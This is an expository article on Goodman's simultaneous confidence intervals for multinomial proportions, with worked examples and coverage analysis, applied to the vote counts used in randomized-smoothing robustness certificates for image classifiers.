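# Simultaneous confidence intervals for multinomial proportions and their use in certifying smoothed classifiers

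## Class votes, proportions and confidence intervals

A multinomial proportion is the long-run share of trials that end in one of several possible outcomes, such as the share of rolls in which a loaded die shows a four. Simultaneous confidence intervals use one batch of trials to give a range for each share, so that all the ranges contain their true shares at once with at least a stated probability. The statistician Leo Goodman published a well-known large-sample formula for them in 1965. The same problem later arose in randomized smoothing, a machine learning technique that certifies that a classifier's label for an image will stay the same under any sufficiently small change to the image. The classifier votes on many noisy copies of the image, and the certificate depends on how precisely those votes estimate the underlying proportions.

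Certificates are needed because a barely perceptible change to an image, chosen to maximise a neural network's error, can make the network misclassify it, as Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) found in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, attributed this to the networks' largely linear behaviour, which lets tiny changes to many thousands of pixels, each in the harmful direction, add up to a large change in the output. The weakness persists, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (February 2026) still opens with a picture of a panda that a network labels correctly and a second picture, identical to the human eye, that the same network gets wrong. Testing against known attacks cannot show that a label is safe, because a different attack may succeed where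 those failed, and stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. A certificate covers all small changes, so it does not depend on anyone being able to find the harmful one.

### One image, many votes

Randomized smoothing starts from a base classifier, which can be any model that gives each input one label. A vote is the label the base classifier gives to a noisy copy of an image, made by adding an independent normal draw of standard deviation $\sigma$ to each pixel value. The smoothed classifier returns the label that the base classifier gives most often under such noise. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an input can move before that label could change. Their formula uses the class probabilities, or the long-run share of votes each class would receive at that input.

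Nobody can compute those shares exactly for a neural network, since that would mean adding up the network's behaviour over every possible noise pattern. The practical substitute is to draw a finite number of noisy copies, $n$, and count. Suppose, as an invented example, that a base classifier with $K = 10$ classes labels 1,000 noisy copies of one photograph of a cat:

| | Cat | Dog | Frog | Deer | Bird | Horse | Truck | Airplane | Car | Ship |
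|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | 640 | 210 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 15 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Cat leads dog by 64% of the votes to 21%, but another thousand draws on the same photograph might have given cat 655 votes, or 622. The smoothed classifier's label and certified radius (the distance within which no change to the input alters that label) both depend on the class probabilities, and the table contains only estimates of them.

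### How the counts vary

The way the votes arise determines how far such a table can stray from the truth. Whoever runs the procedure fixes $n$ in advance and draws each noise pattern independently of the rest. Every noisy copy yields exactly one label. The photograph, the noise level and the base classifier stay the same throughout, so each vote has the same probability $p_i$ of going to class $i$. Counts $N_1, \dots, N_K$ that arise under these conditions follow a multinomial distribution:

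$$P(N_1 = n_1, \dots, N_K = n_K) = \frac{n!}{n_1! \cdots n_K!}\, p_1^{n_1} \cdots p_K^{n_K}.$$

The product of powers is the probability of any one sequence of labels with those counts, and the fraction in front is the number of such sequences. For example, if three classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, five votes can split three, one and one in 20 sequences. Each has probability $0.6^3 \times 0.3 \times 0.1 = 0.00648$, so the split has a probability of about 0.13.

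For a single class the picture is simpler. Merge the other nine classes into "not cat", and every vote becomes a toss of a biased coin that lands on cat with probability $p$. The cat count on its own therefore follows a binomial distribution, with

$$P(N = k) = \binom{n}{k} p^k (1-p)^{n-k},$$

a mean of $np$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{np(1-p)}$. If cat's true probability were 0.64, the count would typically stray from 640 by about 15 votes in either direction, or 1.5 percentage points.

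Each of the ten counts is binomial, but they are not independent because they must add up to $n$. The covariance between the counts of classes $i$ and $j$ is $-np_ip_j$, which is negative whenever both classes have nonzero probability. If the true probabilities matched the shares in the table, the correlation between the cat and dog counts would be about −0.69. A sample that overestimates the probability of cat will therefore tend to underestimate that of dog.

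Smoothing meets the assumptions of this model more reliably than most of its other uses do. A computer generates the noise, so the votes are independent and the class probabilities are constant by design, as long as the random number generator is sound. In an opinion poll, by contrast, some people refuse to answer, and the population changes while the poll is under way. The uncertainty that remains in smoothing is sampling error, which confidence intervals measure.

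### Confidence intervals and what the probability refers to

A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a rule that contains the unknown value in at least a stated share of repetitions. In symbols, a rule that turns votes into a lower end $L$ and an upper end $U$ has confidence level $1-\alpha$ if

$$P(L \le p \le U) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

whatever the true $p$ may be. The number $\alpha$ is the allowed failure probability. Coverage is the actual probability on the left-hand side, and it need not equal the stated level. Goodman's intervals rest on a large-sample approximation, so their coverage can fall short of $1-\alpha$. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which comes from exact binomial tails, never falls short at any sample size. Its coverage is usually above the stated level instead, partly because counts are whole numbers and the rule cannot hit 95% exactly at every $p$. This caution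 has a price in smoothing. As *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) points out, certificates built on Clopper–Pearson intervals understate how robust the classifier is.

A two-sided 95% confidence interval normally allows a 2.5% chance that the whole range lies above the true proportion and a 2.5% chance that it lies below. The simplest normal approximation takes the observed share plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, which gives a range from 0.610 to 0.670 for the cat count. A one-sided lower bound allows the full 5% for the bound landing above the true proportion. The multiplier then drops to 1.645, and the bound is 0.615, slightly higher than the lower end of the two-sided range. A one-sided bound is enough for certification, because a lower bound for cat that is too high could produce a false certificate, while one that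 is too low only makes the certificate weaker. Cohen and colleagues therefore use a one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound for the winning class.

In the phrase "with probability $1-\alpha$", the probability refers to the random votes and the intervals computed from them. The class probability $p$ is a fixed property of the photograph, the base classifier and the noise level, and Cohen and colleagues describe such quantities as "fixed but unknown". Jerzy Neyman developed the theory of confidence intervals in the 1930s. *Bayesian prediction intervals for assessing P-value variability in prospective replication studies* recounts that he wanted to avoid placing a prior distribution on the unknown value, so he treated the endpoints as random instead. If the same photograph were certified many times, with a thousand new noise draws each time, the lower bound would vary from run to run while $p$ stayed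 the same, and a valid 95% rule would put the bound above $p$ in at most 5% of runs.

Once the votes are counted, nothing random is left. A lower bound of 0.615 on cat's probability either holds or doesn't, and the theory does not give that particular bound a 95% probability of holding. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* calls the contrary belief the Fundamental Confidence Fallacy, and traces it to confusing what holds before the data arrive with what holds after. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, a systematic review, found this mistake in every population that researchers had examined, including people with long experience and substantial education.

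Cohen and colleagues mostly ran their procedure with $\alpha = 0.001$, so on any given image it had at most a 0.1% chance, over the noise draws, of returning a radius that was too large. This error rate describes the procedure and does not imply that a particular certificate, once issued, has a 99.9% probability of being true. Calculating that probability would require a prior distribution over the class probabilities, which these intervals do not use.

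### Several intervals at once

A table with ten classes invites ten intervals. Suppose each has exactly 95% coverage. The chance that all ten contain their true values together, the simultaneous coverage, can be much lower than 95%, because there are now ten ways to go wrong. If the ten misses were independent events, the chance of at least one would be

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

For a hundred independent 95% intervals, the probability that at least one misses its true proportion would be 99.4%. But class counts are not independent, because a vote for one class is a vote the others don't get. Without independence, the probability of at least one miss among ten such intervals could be anywhere from 5%, if all ten always missed together, to 50%, if no two ever did.

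The upper figure comes from the union bound, which states that the chance of at least one of several errors is at most the sum of their separate chances. Whenever any interval misses, the number of misses is at least 1, so the average number of misses, here $10 \times 0.05 = 0.5$, is at least the chance that any interval misses. The bound holds however the errors depend on one another, which makes it well suited to multinomial counts.

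By the same inequality, if each of $m$ statements has a failure probability of at most $\alpha/m$, the probability that at least one fails is at most $\alpha$. This is the Bonferroni correction. For example, ten intervals at 99.5% each have simultaneous coverage of at least 95%. The shares of $\alpha$ can be unequal if they are fixed before anyone looks at the votes, so an analyst could allot more of $\alpha$ to the winning class than to the others.

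Dividing by $m$ has been criticised when $m$ is large. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Caillon and colleagues, 2025) describes giving each of $K$ classes $\alpha/K$ as a limitation when classes are many and votes are few, as with ImageNet, an image collection with 1,000 classes. The intervals widen mainly because ten statements must all be true instead of one, and the union bound itself adds little. If ten 99.5% intervals missed independently, at least one would miss 4.9% of the time, close to the 5% that the union bound allows. Under the normal approximation, the multiplier on the standard error rises from 1.96 for a single 95% interval to 2.81 for ten simultaneous ones, and to about 4.06 for a thousand. Since the width of an interval shrinks only with the square root of $n$, keeping the original width takes roughly twice as many votes for ten classes and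 a little over four times as many for a thousand. The extra votes require substantial computation when each is a pass through a large network, but their number grows slowly compared with the number of classes.

A certificate needs only a lower bound on $p_A$, the probability of the top class, and an upper bound on $p_B$, the probability of the runner-up, because the certified radius grows as those two bounds move apart. *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (December 2019) therefore treats the task as estimating one-sided simultaneous intervals, and lists Goodman's method among the established ones for simultaneous estimation. With one lower bound for cat and nine upper bounds for the other classes, each of the ten bounds can have a failure probability of 0.005 if the total is to stay at 5%. The rough normal formula then gives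 a lower bound of 0.601 for cat and an upper bound of 0.243 for dog.

For ship, which received no votes, the same formula gives a standard error of zero and an upper bound of zero, but a thousand draws cannot prove that a label never occurs. A sound method must give valid bounds for every column of the table at once. Given these counts and a chosen probability that at least one bound is wrong, it must determine how low the winner's probability could be and how high the others' could be.

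## How Goodman's intervals are built

Goodman's method builds its intervals one class at a time. Let $n_i$ be the number of votes for class $i$, $\hat p_i = n_i/n$ its observed share and $p_i$ its class probability. Over repeated batches of votes the share has mean $p_i$ and variance $p_i(1-p_i)/n$, and its distribution is close to normal when $n$ is large. The squared error divided by that variance will therefore seldom be large. Goodman (1965), in *On Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions*, puts a ceiling $B$ on this ratio, and the interval consists of every candidate value of $p_i$ that keeps the ratio at or below the ceiling. Its two ends solve

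$$(\hat p_i - p_i)^2 = \frac{B\,p_i(1-p_i)}{n}.$$

Earlier intervals satisfy the same equation with a larger constant. Goodman introduced a smaller constant, $B$, that still controls the chance that any of the $K$ intervals misses its true proportion.

### Solving for the two limits

Multiplying both sides by $n$ and collecting the powers of $p_i$ gives a quadratic:

$$(n+B)\,p_i^2 - (2n_i + B)\,p_i + \frac{n_i^2}{n} = 0.$$

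The quadratic formula then yields both limits in closed form:

$$p_i^{\pm} = \frac{B + 2n_i \pm \sqrt{B\left[B + 4n_i(n-n_i)/n\right]}}{2(n+B)}.$$

The minus sign gives the lower limit and the plus sign the upper one. Their midpoint is $(n_i + B/2)/(n+B)$, the share the class would have if it received half of $B$ additional imaginary votes. The interval therefore extends further from the observed share toward one half than away from it. As $n$ grows, the imaginary votes matter less, and the limits approach $\hat p_i \pm \sqrt{B\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)/n}$.

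In the master's thesis *Asymptotic Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for the Probabilities of a Multinomial Distribution*, Quesenberry (1958) proved that, for any positive constant, these limits are real numbers between 0 and 1, the interval contains the observed share, and both limits converge on that share as $n$ grows.

### Why the unknown proportion stands in the variance

The rough normal formula used so far for the cat photograph puts the estimate $\hat p_i$ into the variance, which makes the limits easy to compute. The result is the Wald interval. The equation above keeps the unknown $p_i$ in the variance and gives the score interval, or Wilson interval, which *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) traces to a 1927 paper by Wilson.

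The score interval comes from testing each candidate probability using the standard deviation that candidate implies. Ship received none of the 1,000 votes. If its class probability were 0.005, the standard deviation of its vote share would be 0.0022, so a share of zero would lie 2.24 standard deviations below the mean. The square of this distance is 5.0, which is below Goodman's cutoff of 7.88 for ten classes and $\alpha = 0.05$, so the interval includes 0.005. It excludes 0.01, which gives a squared distance of 10.1. When a class has no votes, the closed form reduces to a lower limit of 0 and an upper limit of $B/(n+B)$, which is 0.0078 here, whereas the Wald formula gave an upper limit of 0.

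The Wald interval can also fail when a class has some votes. Brown and colleagues calculated that, for a true proportion of 0.005, the nominal 95% Wald interval has 94.5% coverage with 591 trials but only 79.2% with 592. The drop comes from samples with exactly one success, which occur about 15% of the time. The interval from such a sample just includes 0.005 at 591 trials and just misses it at 592. The score interval includes 0.005 in both cases, because one success in 592 trials is only 1.1 standard deviations below the mean for a proportion of 0.005.

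### The earlier constant, and what it covers

Quesenberry's thesis began with a practical problem. An agency buys a component, records each failure by type of defect, and wants to know what proportion of failures each type accounts for. The usual tool was Karl Pearson's chi-square statistic, which compares the observed counts with those that a proposed set of proportions would lead one to expect:

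$$X^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{(n_i - np_i)^2}{np_i}.$$

When the proposed proportions are the true ones and $n$ is large, $X^2$ approximately follows a chi-square distribution with $K-1$ degrees of freedom. This is the distribution of a sum of $K-1$ squared independent standard normal variables. The sum has $K-1$ terms rather than $K$ because the counts must add up to $n$.

Quesenberry first tried to split $X^2$ into one piece per class, but the pieces depended on the order of the classes and did not isolate single proportions. He then inverted the whole statistic. Let $A$ be the value that a chi-square variable with $K-1$ degrees of freedom exceeds with probability $\alpha$. The sets of proportions for which $X^2 \le A$ form a region that contains the true set with probability close to $1-\alpha$. The interval for class $i$ runs from the smallest to the largest value of $p_i$ in that region.

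To find the largest value for cat, one must decide how the other nine classes share what remains. Quesenberry showed with Lagrange multipliers that $X^2$ is smallest when those nine keep the same proportions to one another as in the data. Their terms then merge into a single "not cat" term, and the statistic reduces to

$$X^2 = \frac{n(\hat p_i - p_i)^2}{p_i(1-p_i)}.$$

Setting this equal to $A$ gives the quadratic from the start of the section, with $A$ in place of $B$. Quesenberry and David Hurst published these intervals in 1964, and Goodman wrote his article in direct response to their paper.

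With more than two classes, $A$ is larger than it needs to be. The $K$ intervals together form a box around Pearson's region, with corners that lie outside the region. If the true proportions fall in a corner, every interval is correct even though $X^2$ exceeds $A$. The probability that all $K$ intervals are correct is therefore greater than $1-\alpha$, even in the large-sample limit.

R. Z. Gold's work of 1963 makes it clearer what the larger constant covers. Gold gave simultaneous intervals for all linear functions of the proportions, that is, all sums $\sum a_i p_i$ with any fixed weights $a_i$. Cat's probability is one such function, cat minus dog is another, and the combined probability of all the animals is a third. Gold's limits are

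$$\sum a_i\hat p_i \pm \sqrt{\frac{A}{n}\left[\sum a_i^2\hat p_i - \Big(\sum a_i\hat p_i\Big)^2\right]}.$$

The constant $A$ suits this much larger task. For any one choice of weights, take the squared error of the estimate and divide it by its estimated variance. If every class has at least one vote, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the largest value of this ratio, over all possible weights, is

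$$n\sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{(\hat p_i-p_i)^2}{\hat p_i}.$$

This is Pearson's statistic with observed counts in the denominators, and it has the same limiting distribution. All of Gold's intervals contain their true values exactly when this quantity is at most $A$, which happens with probability $1-\alpha$ in the limit. An analyst who might look at any combination of classes, including combinations that the data suggest, needs a constant this large. If only the $K$ separate proportions are of interest, the intervals are wider than necessary because they also allow for infinitely many other combinations.

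### Goodman's constant

Goodman replaced $A$ with the upper $\alpha/K$ point of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom. Equivalently, $B$ is the square of the upper $\alpha/(2K)$ point of the standard normal distribution. The argument is short:

1. For a single class, the squared error divided by its variance approximately follows a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, since it is the square of one nearly normal variable.
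2. It therefore exceeds $B$ with a probability of about $\alpha/K$, and that is the chance that the interval for this class misses.
3. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the $K$ intervals misses is at most $K \times \alpha/K = \alpha$.

For ten classes at $\alpha = 0.05$, $A$ is 16.92 and $B$ is 7.88. Goodman's two-sided intervals for the photograph run from 0.596 to 0.681 for cat and from 0.176 to 0.248 for dog. With the older constant, $A$, cat's interval would run from 0.576 to 0.700. A user who needs only a lower bound for cat and upper bounds for the other nine classes can instead use the square of the upper $\alpha/K$ normal point, 6.63, which gives bounds of 0.600 for cat and 0.245 for dog.

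The advantage grows with the number of classes, because $A$ increases roughly in proportion to $K$ while $B$ increases only with the logarithm of $K$. At a thousand classes and $\alpha = 0.05$, $A$ is about 1,074 and $B$ about 16.4. The older intervals would therefore need about 65 times as many votes to reach the same width, for any class with enough votes for the large-sample comparison to apply. For a classifier trained on ImageNet, the older joint intervals would take far too much computation to be useful.

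Goodman's constant $B$ is sometimes larger than the older constant $A$. With two classes, $p_2 = 1 - p_1$, so the two intervals are correct or wrong together. The union bound counts this one error twice and gives $B = 5.02$ at $\alpha = 0.05$, whereas $A = 3.84$ gives exactly 95% coverage in the limit of large samples. Goodman therefore recommends replacing $A$ with $B$ only for $K > 2$ and at the usual probability levels, such as 0.01, 0.05 or 0.10. With three classes and an unusually large $\alpha$ of 0.20, $A$ is 3.22 and $B$ is 3.36, so $A$ gives the shorter intervals. Both constants depend only on $K$ and $\alpha$, so a user can compute them before seeing any data and take the smaller.

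### The 870 failed machines

To show the difference, Goodman reanalysed the example from the 1964 paper, in which 870 failed machines were classified by ten modes of failure. Quesenberry and Hurst had used $\alpha = 0.10$, for which the chi-square distribution with nine degrees of freedom gives $A = 14.6837$. Goodman's constant is the upper 1% point of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom, $B = 6.6349$.

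The most common mode accounts for 297 failures, or 34.1% of the total. The quantity under the square root needs

$$\frac{4n_i(n-n_i)}{n} = \frac{4 \times 297 \times 573}{870} = 782.44,$$

so the root itself is

$$\sqrt{6.6349 \times (6.6349 + 782.44)} = 72.36.$$

The other part of the numerator is $6.6349 + 2 \times 297 = 600.63$, and the denominator is $2 \times (870 + 6.6349) = 1753.27$. The limits are

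$$\frac{600.63 - 72.36}{1753.27} = 0.301 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{600.63 + 72.36}{1753.27} = 0.384.$$

The same calculation with $A$ gives 0.283 and 0.405. The full set of intervals is as follows.

| Mode | Failures | Observed share | Quesenberry–Hurst interval | Goodman interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.006 | 0.001 to 0.027 | 0.002 to 0.017 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.013 | 0.004 to 0.037 | 0.006 to 0.027 |
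| 3 | 19 | 0.022 | 0.009 to 0.050 | 0.012 to 0.039 |
| 4 | 30 | 0.034 | 0.017 to 0.067 | 0.022 to 0.054 |
| 5 | 58 | 0.067 | 0.041 to 0.107 | 0.048 to 0.092 |
| 6 | 67 | 0.077 | 0.049 to 0.119 | 0.057 to 0.104 |
| 7 | 92 | 0.106 | 0.072 to 0.152 | 0.082 to 0.136 |
| 8 | 118 | 0.136 | 0.097 to 0.186 | 0.108 to 0.168 |
| 9 | 173 | 0.199 | 0.152 to 0.256 | 0.166 to 0.236 |
| 10 | 297 | 0.341 | 0.283 to 0.405 | 0.301 to 0.384 |

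As the sample grows, the ratio of the two lengths converges to $\sqrt{B/A}$, which is 0.67 here, so Goodman's intervals are about a third shorter. The ratio for the tenth mode is already close to 0.67. The interval for the rarest mode shrinks more, by about 40%, because with only five failures the imaginary observations still matter, and the older method adds more than twice as many. The limits in the table are also lopsided for rare outcomes. For the first mode, the upper limit is about three times as far from the observed share as the lower limit. The Wald formula with the same constant would put the lower limit below zero.

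Goodman's argument also shows how conservative the older intervals were. A chi-square variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 14.6837 with probability about 0.00013. By the union bound, the chance that at least one of the ten older intervals misses its true proportion is at most about 0.0013 in large samples. Goodman reports this chance as less than 0.002, whereas Quesenberry and Hurst were willing to accept 0.10.

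The last class gets its own interval, even though its probability is one minus the sum of the other nine, because subtraction adds up the uncertainty of all nine. The first nine Goodman intervals in the table imply only that the tenth proportion lies between 0.127 and 0.497, while the direct interval runs from 0.301 to 0.384. Goodman proved that for the simpler Wald-type intervals the direct one is always shorter.

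### Unequal shares of the error

Goodman also lets each class $i$ have its own failure probability $\alpha_i$, with $\alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_K = \alpha$. Each class then has its own constant $B_i$, the upper $\alpha_i$ point of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom.

Suppose someone had singled out cat before drawing the 1,000 votes. They could then assign half of the 5% failure probability to cat and split the other half equally among the other nine classes. Cat's constant falls from 7.88 to 5.02, and its lower limit rises from 0.596 to 0.605. The constant for each other class rises to 8.95, but dog's upper limit rises only from 0.248 to 0.251. The gap between the two limits therefore widens slightly, from 0.348 to 0.354. This happens because a normal multiplier changes slowly once the failure probability is already small, so reducing the other nine classes' shares has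 little effect on their limits.

### Differences and ratios

The same reasoning extends to comparisons between classes. The difference $\hat p_i - \hat p_j$ has the variance

$$\frac{p_i + p_j - (p_i - p_j)^2}{n},$$

which includes the effect of the negative covariance between the counts. There are $K(K-1)/2$ pairs of classes, so Goodman takes $C$, the upper point of the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom at $\alpha$ divided by that number, and sets the limits at

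$$\hat p_i - \hat p_j \pm \sqrt{\frac{C\left[\hat p_i + \hat p_j - (\hat p_i - \hat p_j)^2\right]}{n}}.$$

These limits use the estimates in the variance, as Gold's formula does, so they lack the protection that the score form gives when counts are small.

Ten classes make 45 pairs, and at $\alpha = 0.05$ the constant is about 10.6, still well below Gold's 16.9. The interval for cat's lead over dog runs from 0.346 to 0.514. Subtracting dog's upper limit from cat's lower limit gives almost the same lower end, 0.348. Subtraction is more conservative than necessary because it allows for both shares being wrong by their full margins at once, but the direct method divides the allowed error among 45 comparisons instead of ten classes. In this example the two effects nearly cancel.

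A shorter list of comparisons gives narrower intervals. For any $M$ linear functions chosen in advance, Goodman computes the upper $\alpha/M$ point of the chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom and uses it in place of $A$ whenever it is smaller. If cat was chosen before the votes came in and is compared only with each of the other nine classes, $M$ is 9 and the lower limit on cat's lead over dog rises to 0.358. A user who wants intervals for all the individual proportions and all the pairwise differences together can treat them as one list of $K(K+1)/2$ statements, or 55 for ten classes.

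For ratios, Goodman works with logarithms. The estimated variance of $\log(\hat p_i/\hat p_j)$ is simply $1/n_i + 1/n_j$, because the terms that come from the fixed total cancel. Taking exponentials of the limits for the logarithm gives an interval for the ratio itself:

$$\frac{n_i}{n_j}\exp\left(\pm\sqrt{C\left(\frac{1}{n_i}+\frac{1}{n_j}\right)}\right).$$

Cat received 3.05 times as many votes as dog, and the interval for this ratio, simultaneous over all 45 pairs, is 2.35 to 3.95. The formula fails if either class has no votes, because one of the reciprocals is then infinite. It therefore can't give an interval for any ratio involving ship, which received no votes.

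### What holds as the number of votes grows

Goodman's theorem guarantees that, for any fixed set of class probabilities, the probability that all $K$ intervals are correct approaches a value of at least $1-\alpha$ as the number of votes $n$ grows. It does not specify how many votes are enough.

The union bound holds at every sample size, so any shortfall in coverage at a given $n$ must come from the normal approximation. Bailey (1980), in *Large Sample Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for the Multinomial Probabilities*, describes Goodman's method as assuming that each class count is close to normally distributed. Rare classes violate this assumption. A class with a true probability of 0.0001 receives at least one vote in 1,000 draws about 9.5% of the time, and a single vote puts its lower limit just above 0.0001. Its interval therefore misses the true probability in about 9.5% of batches,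 although the method allots it an error of 0.5%.

Later work, including *Exact Confidence Coefficients of Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions* (2007), provides ways to calculate the worst-case coverage at a fixed sample size. In everyday use, people instead follow a rule of thumb that every class should have a count of at least five. This recommendation appears in the documentation for *multinomial_proportions_confint*, a function in the Python statistics library statsmodels that uses Goodman's method by default. Four of the ten classes in the cat example have counts below five.

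## How well Goodman's intervals hold in finite samples, and the alternatives

The union bound makes Goodman's intervals slightly too wide, which raises their coverage. The normal approximation can lower it, because it replaces each count's distribution with a smooth, symmetric one. When a count is small, this can put a limit on the wrong side of the class probability much more often than the user has allowed.

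The union bound makes Goodman's intervals only slightly conservative. With three equally likely classes and $\alpha = 0.05$, their coverage approaches about 95.6% as the number of votes grows, and with more equally likely classes it is even closer to 95%. The normal approximation can cause much larger errors in coverage. Drawing more votes does not remove the problem, because for any number of votes $n$, a class can have a probability so small that its expected vote count is below one.

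### What the coverage studies found

May and Johnson (1997), in *Properties of simultaneous confidence intervals for multinomial proportions*, tested six methods by simulation. As quoted in a SAS (2017) guide to the same methods, they found that Goodman's score intervals do well in most practical situations if there are more than two classes, every count is above five and the number of classes is "not too large". The versions that used estimated variances were "poor", and the other methods had reasonable coverage but often gave intervals that were too wide.

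A simulation includes only some sets of class probabilities and may miss the one with the lowest coverage. *Exact Confidence Coefficients of Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions* computes the lowest coverage exactly. Coverage jumps only where a class probability crosses an endpoint of one of the possible intervals. Between jumps it changes smoothly and is lowest at an edge of the region, so only the combinations of endpoints need checking. With three classes and five votes, there are 47 combinations. For the Quesenberry–Hurst intervals at a nominal 95%, the lowest coverage with three classes is 76.6% at five votes and 77.5% at 100. These figures require only the intervals for the first two classes to contain the true probabilities, and requiring the third as well can't raise them.

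The worst-case coverage hardly changes with $n$. It occurs when two classes are rare, each with a probability just below the lower limit that a single vote would give it, which is about $0.127/n$. One vote for either class then makes its interval miss, and the chance that neither receives a vote is about $e^{-2 \times 0.127} = 0.775$ for any $n$. Goodman's constant for three classes puts the limit at about $0.132/n$, which lowers the worst-case coverage to about 77%.

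Coverage gets worse with more classes. Suppose that nine of ten classes each have a probability just below $0.102/n$, or about 0.0001 for 1,000 votes. Goodman's nominal 95% intervals are then all correct only if none of the nine receives a vote, which happens in about 40% of batches. With a thousand classes, if 5.4% of the class probability is spread evenly over 999 of them, almost every batch of 1,000 votes will include a class whose lower limit is too high. In all these examples, the failure is in the lower limit of a rare class.

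*Exact Confidence Coefficients of Simultaneous Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions* separately proves that intervals combining Goodman's constant with an estimated variance have a worst-case coverage of zero. A sufficiently rare class will nearly always have no votes, and its interval then runs from 0 to 0, as ship's did under the Wald formula. This result does not apply to the score intervals that Goodman recommended.

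A much-cited table makes Goodman's method look far worse than it is. Sison and Glaz (1995), in *Simultaneous Confidence Intervals and Sample Size Determination for Multinomial Proportions*, proposed a rival method and compared it with three older ones. In an artificial example with 50 classes and five observations in each, they report a coverage of 0.113 for Goodman's nominal 95% intervals. Their figure matches a different probability, which is the chance that the shares in a new sample would all fall inside the intervals from the old sample if the old shares were the true ones. Goodman's interval for a class with five observations runs from 0.005 to 0.075, so a new sample misses at least one interval whenever any class has fewer than two observations, which happens most of the time with 50 classes.

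The actual coverage, with new intervals for each sample, is much higher than 11%. If every class has a true probability of 0.02, Goodman's interval misses only when a class receives 13 or more of the 250 observations. This happens with probability about 0.0018 per class, so the simultaneous coverage is about 91%, which is below the nominal 95%. The rival method scores 0.970 in the same table, largely because it chooses its intervals to bring the quantity reported there close to 0.95.

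### The rule of five

Goodman's 1965 article does not require a minimum count. The number five comes from the convention of using the chi-square distribution for Pearson's test only when every cell has an expected count of at least five. May and Johnson, in *Constructing two-sided simultaneous confidence intervals for multinomial proportions for small counts*, describe large-sample intervals as relying on the same condition. The statsmodels manual applies the rule to the observed counts instead, since the expected ones are unknown. *Confidence Intervals for Multinomial Proportions*, the manual for an R function by Villacorta Iglesias and Signorell, lists Goodman's method among eight and states no minimum.

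No single number is likely to work. Agresti (1992), reviewing exact methods for tables of counts, wrote that simulations had shown it to be "hopeless" to expect simple guidelines on when large-sample approximations are adequate. He added that they can be very poor even in large samples if a table mixes small and large expected counts. Votes on a clear photograph have this mix, because one class gets nearly all of them and the rest share a handful.

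The rule also does not account for how small $\alpha$ is. The normal approximation is least accurate far out in the tails, and certificates use tails well beyond those of an ordinary 95% interval. For ten classes at $\alpha = 0.01$, Goodman's two-sided intervals allow each limit a failure probability of 0.0005, which makes $B = 10.83$. The next table compares his limits with exact ones for a class that receives few of many votes. All limits are multiplied by $n$ to give expected numbers of votes.

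| Votes received | Goodman's lower limit | Exact lower limit | Largest chance that Goodman's lower limit is too high | Goodman's upper limit | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none | 10.8 | 7.6 |
| 1 | 0.078 | 0.0005 | 7.5% | 12.7 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.032 | 3.2% | 14.6 | 12.1 |
| 5 | 1.28 | 0.63 | 1.0% | 19.5 | 17.4 |
| 10 | 3.68 | 2.70 | 0.5% | 27.1 | 25.3 |

The fourth column assumes that the true probability lies just below Goodman's limit. After one vote, the limit can then be too high 7.5% of the time, which is 150 times the intended rate. Five votes are enough for the method to be considered safe under the rule of five, but the failure rate is still up to 20 times the intended rate. Even after 100 votes, it can be about double.

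Bailey recommended correcting Goodman's intervals for continuity by moving each count by half a vote before computing the limits, because counts are whole numbers. After one vote, this correction lowers the limit from 0.078 to 0.021 and the largest failure rate from 7.5% to 2.1%. Bailey also found that intervals based on a square-root or angular transformation of the counts are shorter than Goodman's when counts are small.

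### Which limits are at risk

Goodman's upper limits in the table are all higher than the exact ones. When a class receives no votes, its upper limit of 10.8 is too low only if the true expected count is above 10.8. The chance of receiving no votes is then at most $e^{-10.8}$, or about 0.00002, compared with the 0.0005 that the method allows. For rare classes, the upper limits are therefore conservative, but the lower limits are too high more often than they should be.

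The cause is skewness. The count of a rare class cannot fall below zero but can occasionally be much larger than expected, so its distribution has a thin left tail and a heavy right one. An upper limit fails when a count is unusually low, and a lower limit fails when it is unusually high. If $z$ is the normal multiplier and $a$ the failure probability intended for one limit, the standard correction for skewness gives

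$$\text{chance that the lower limit is too high} \approx a + \frac{(1-2p)(z^2-1)}{6\sqrt{np(1-p)}}\,\varphi(z),$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For the upper limit the plus sign becomes a minus. In a two-sided interval the two corrections cancel, so the total error can look right when each side is wrong. *Evaluating alternative one sided coverage intervals for a proportion* (2009) likewise names skewness as a reason why good one-sided limits can be harder to construct than two-sided ones.

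The sign of the correction depends on whether $p$ is above or below one half. The runner-up's probability can't exceed one half, so the correction makes the certificate's upper bound on $p_B$ safer. If $p_A$ is above one half, the correction also makes the lower bound on $p_A$ safer, because a lower bound on a common class such as "cat" is equivalent to an upper bound on the rarer "not cat". If cat received all 1,000 votes, Goodman's lower limit at a failure probability of 0.0005 would be 0.9893, while the exact one is 0.9924. His approximation would make the certificate weaker than necessary but still valid.

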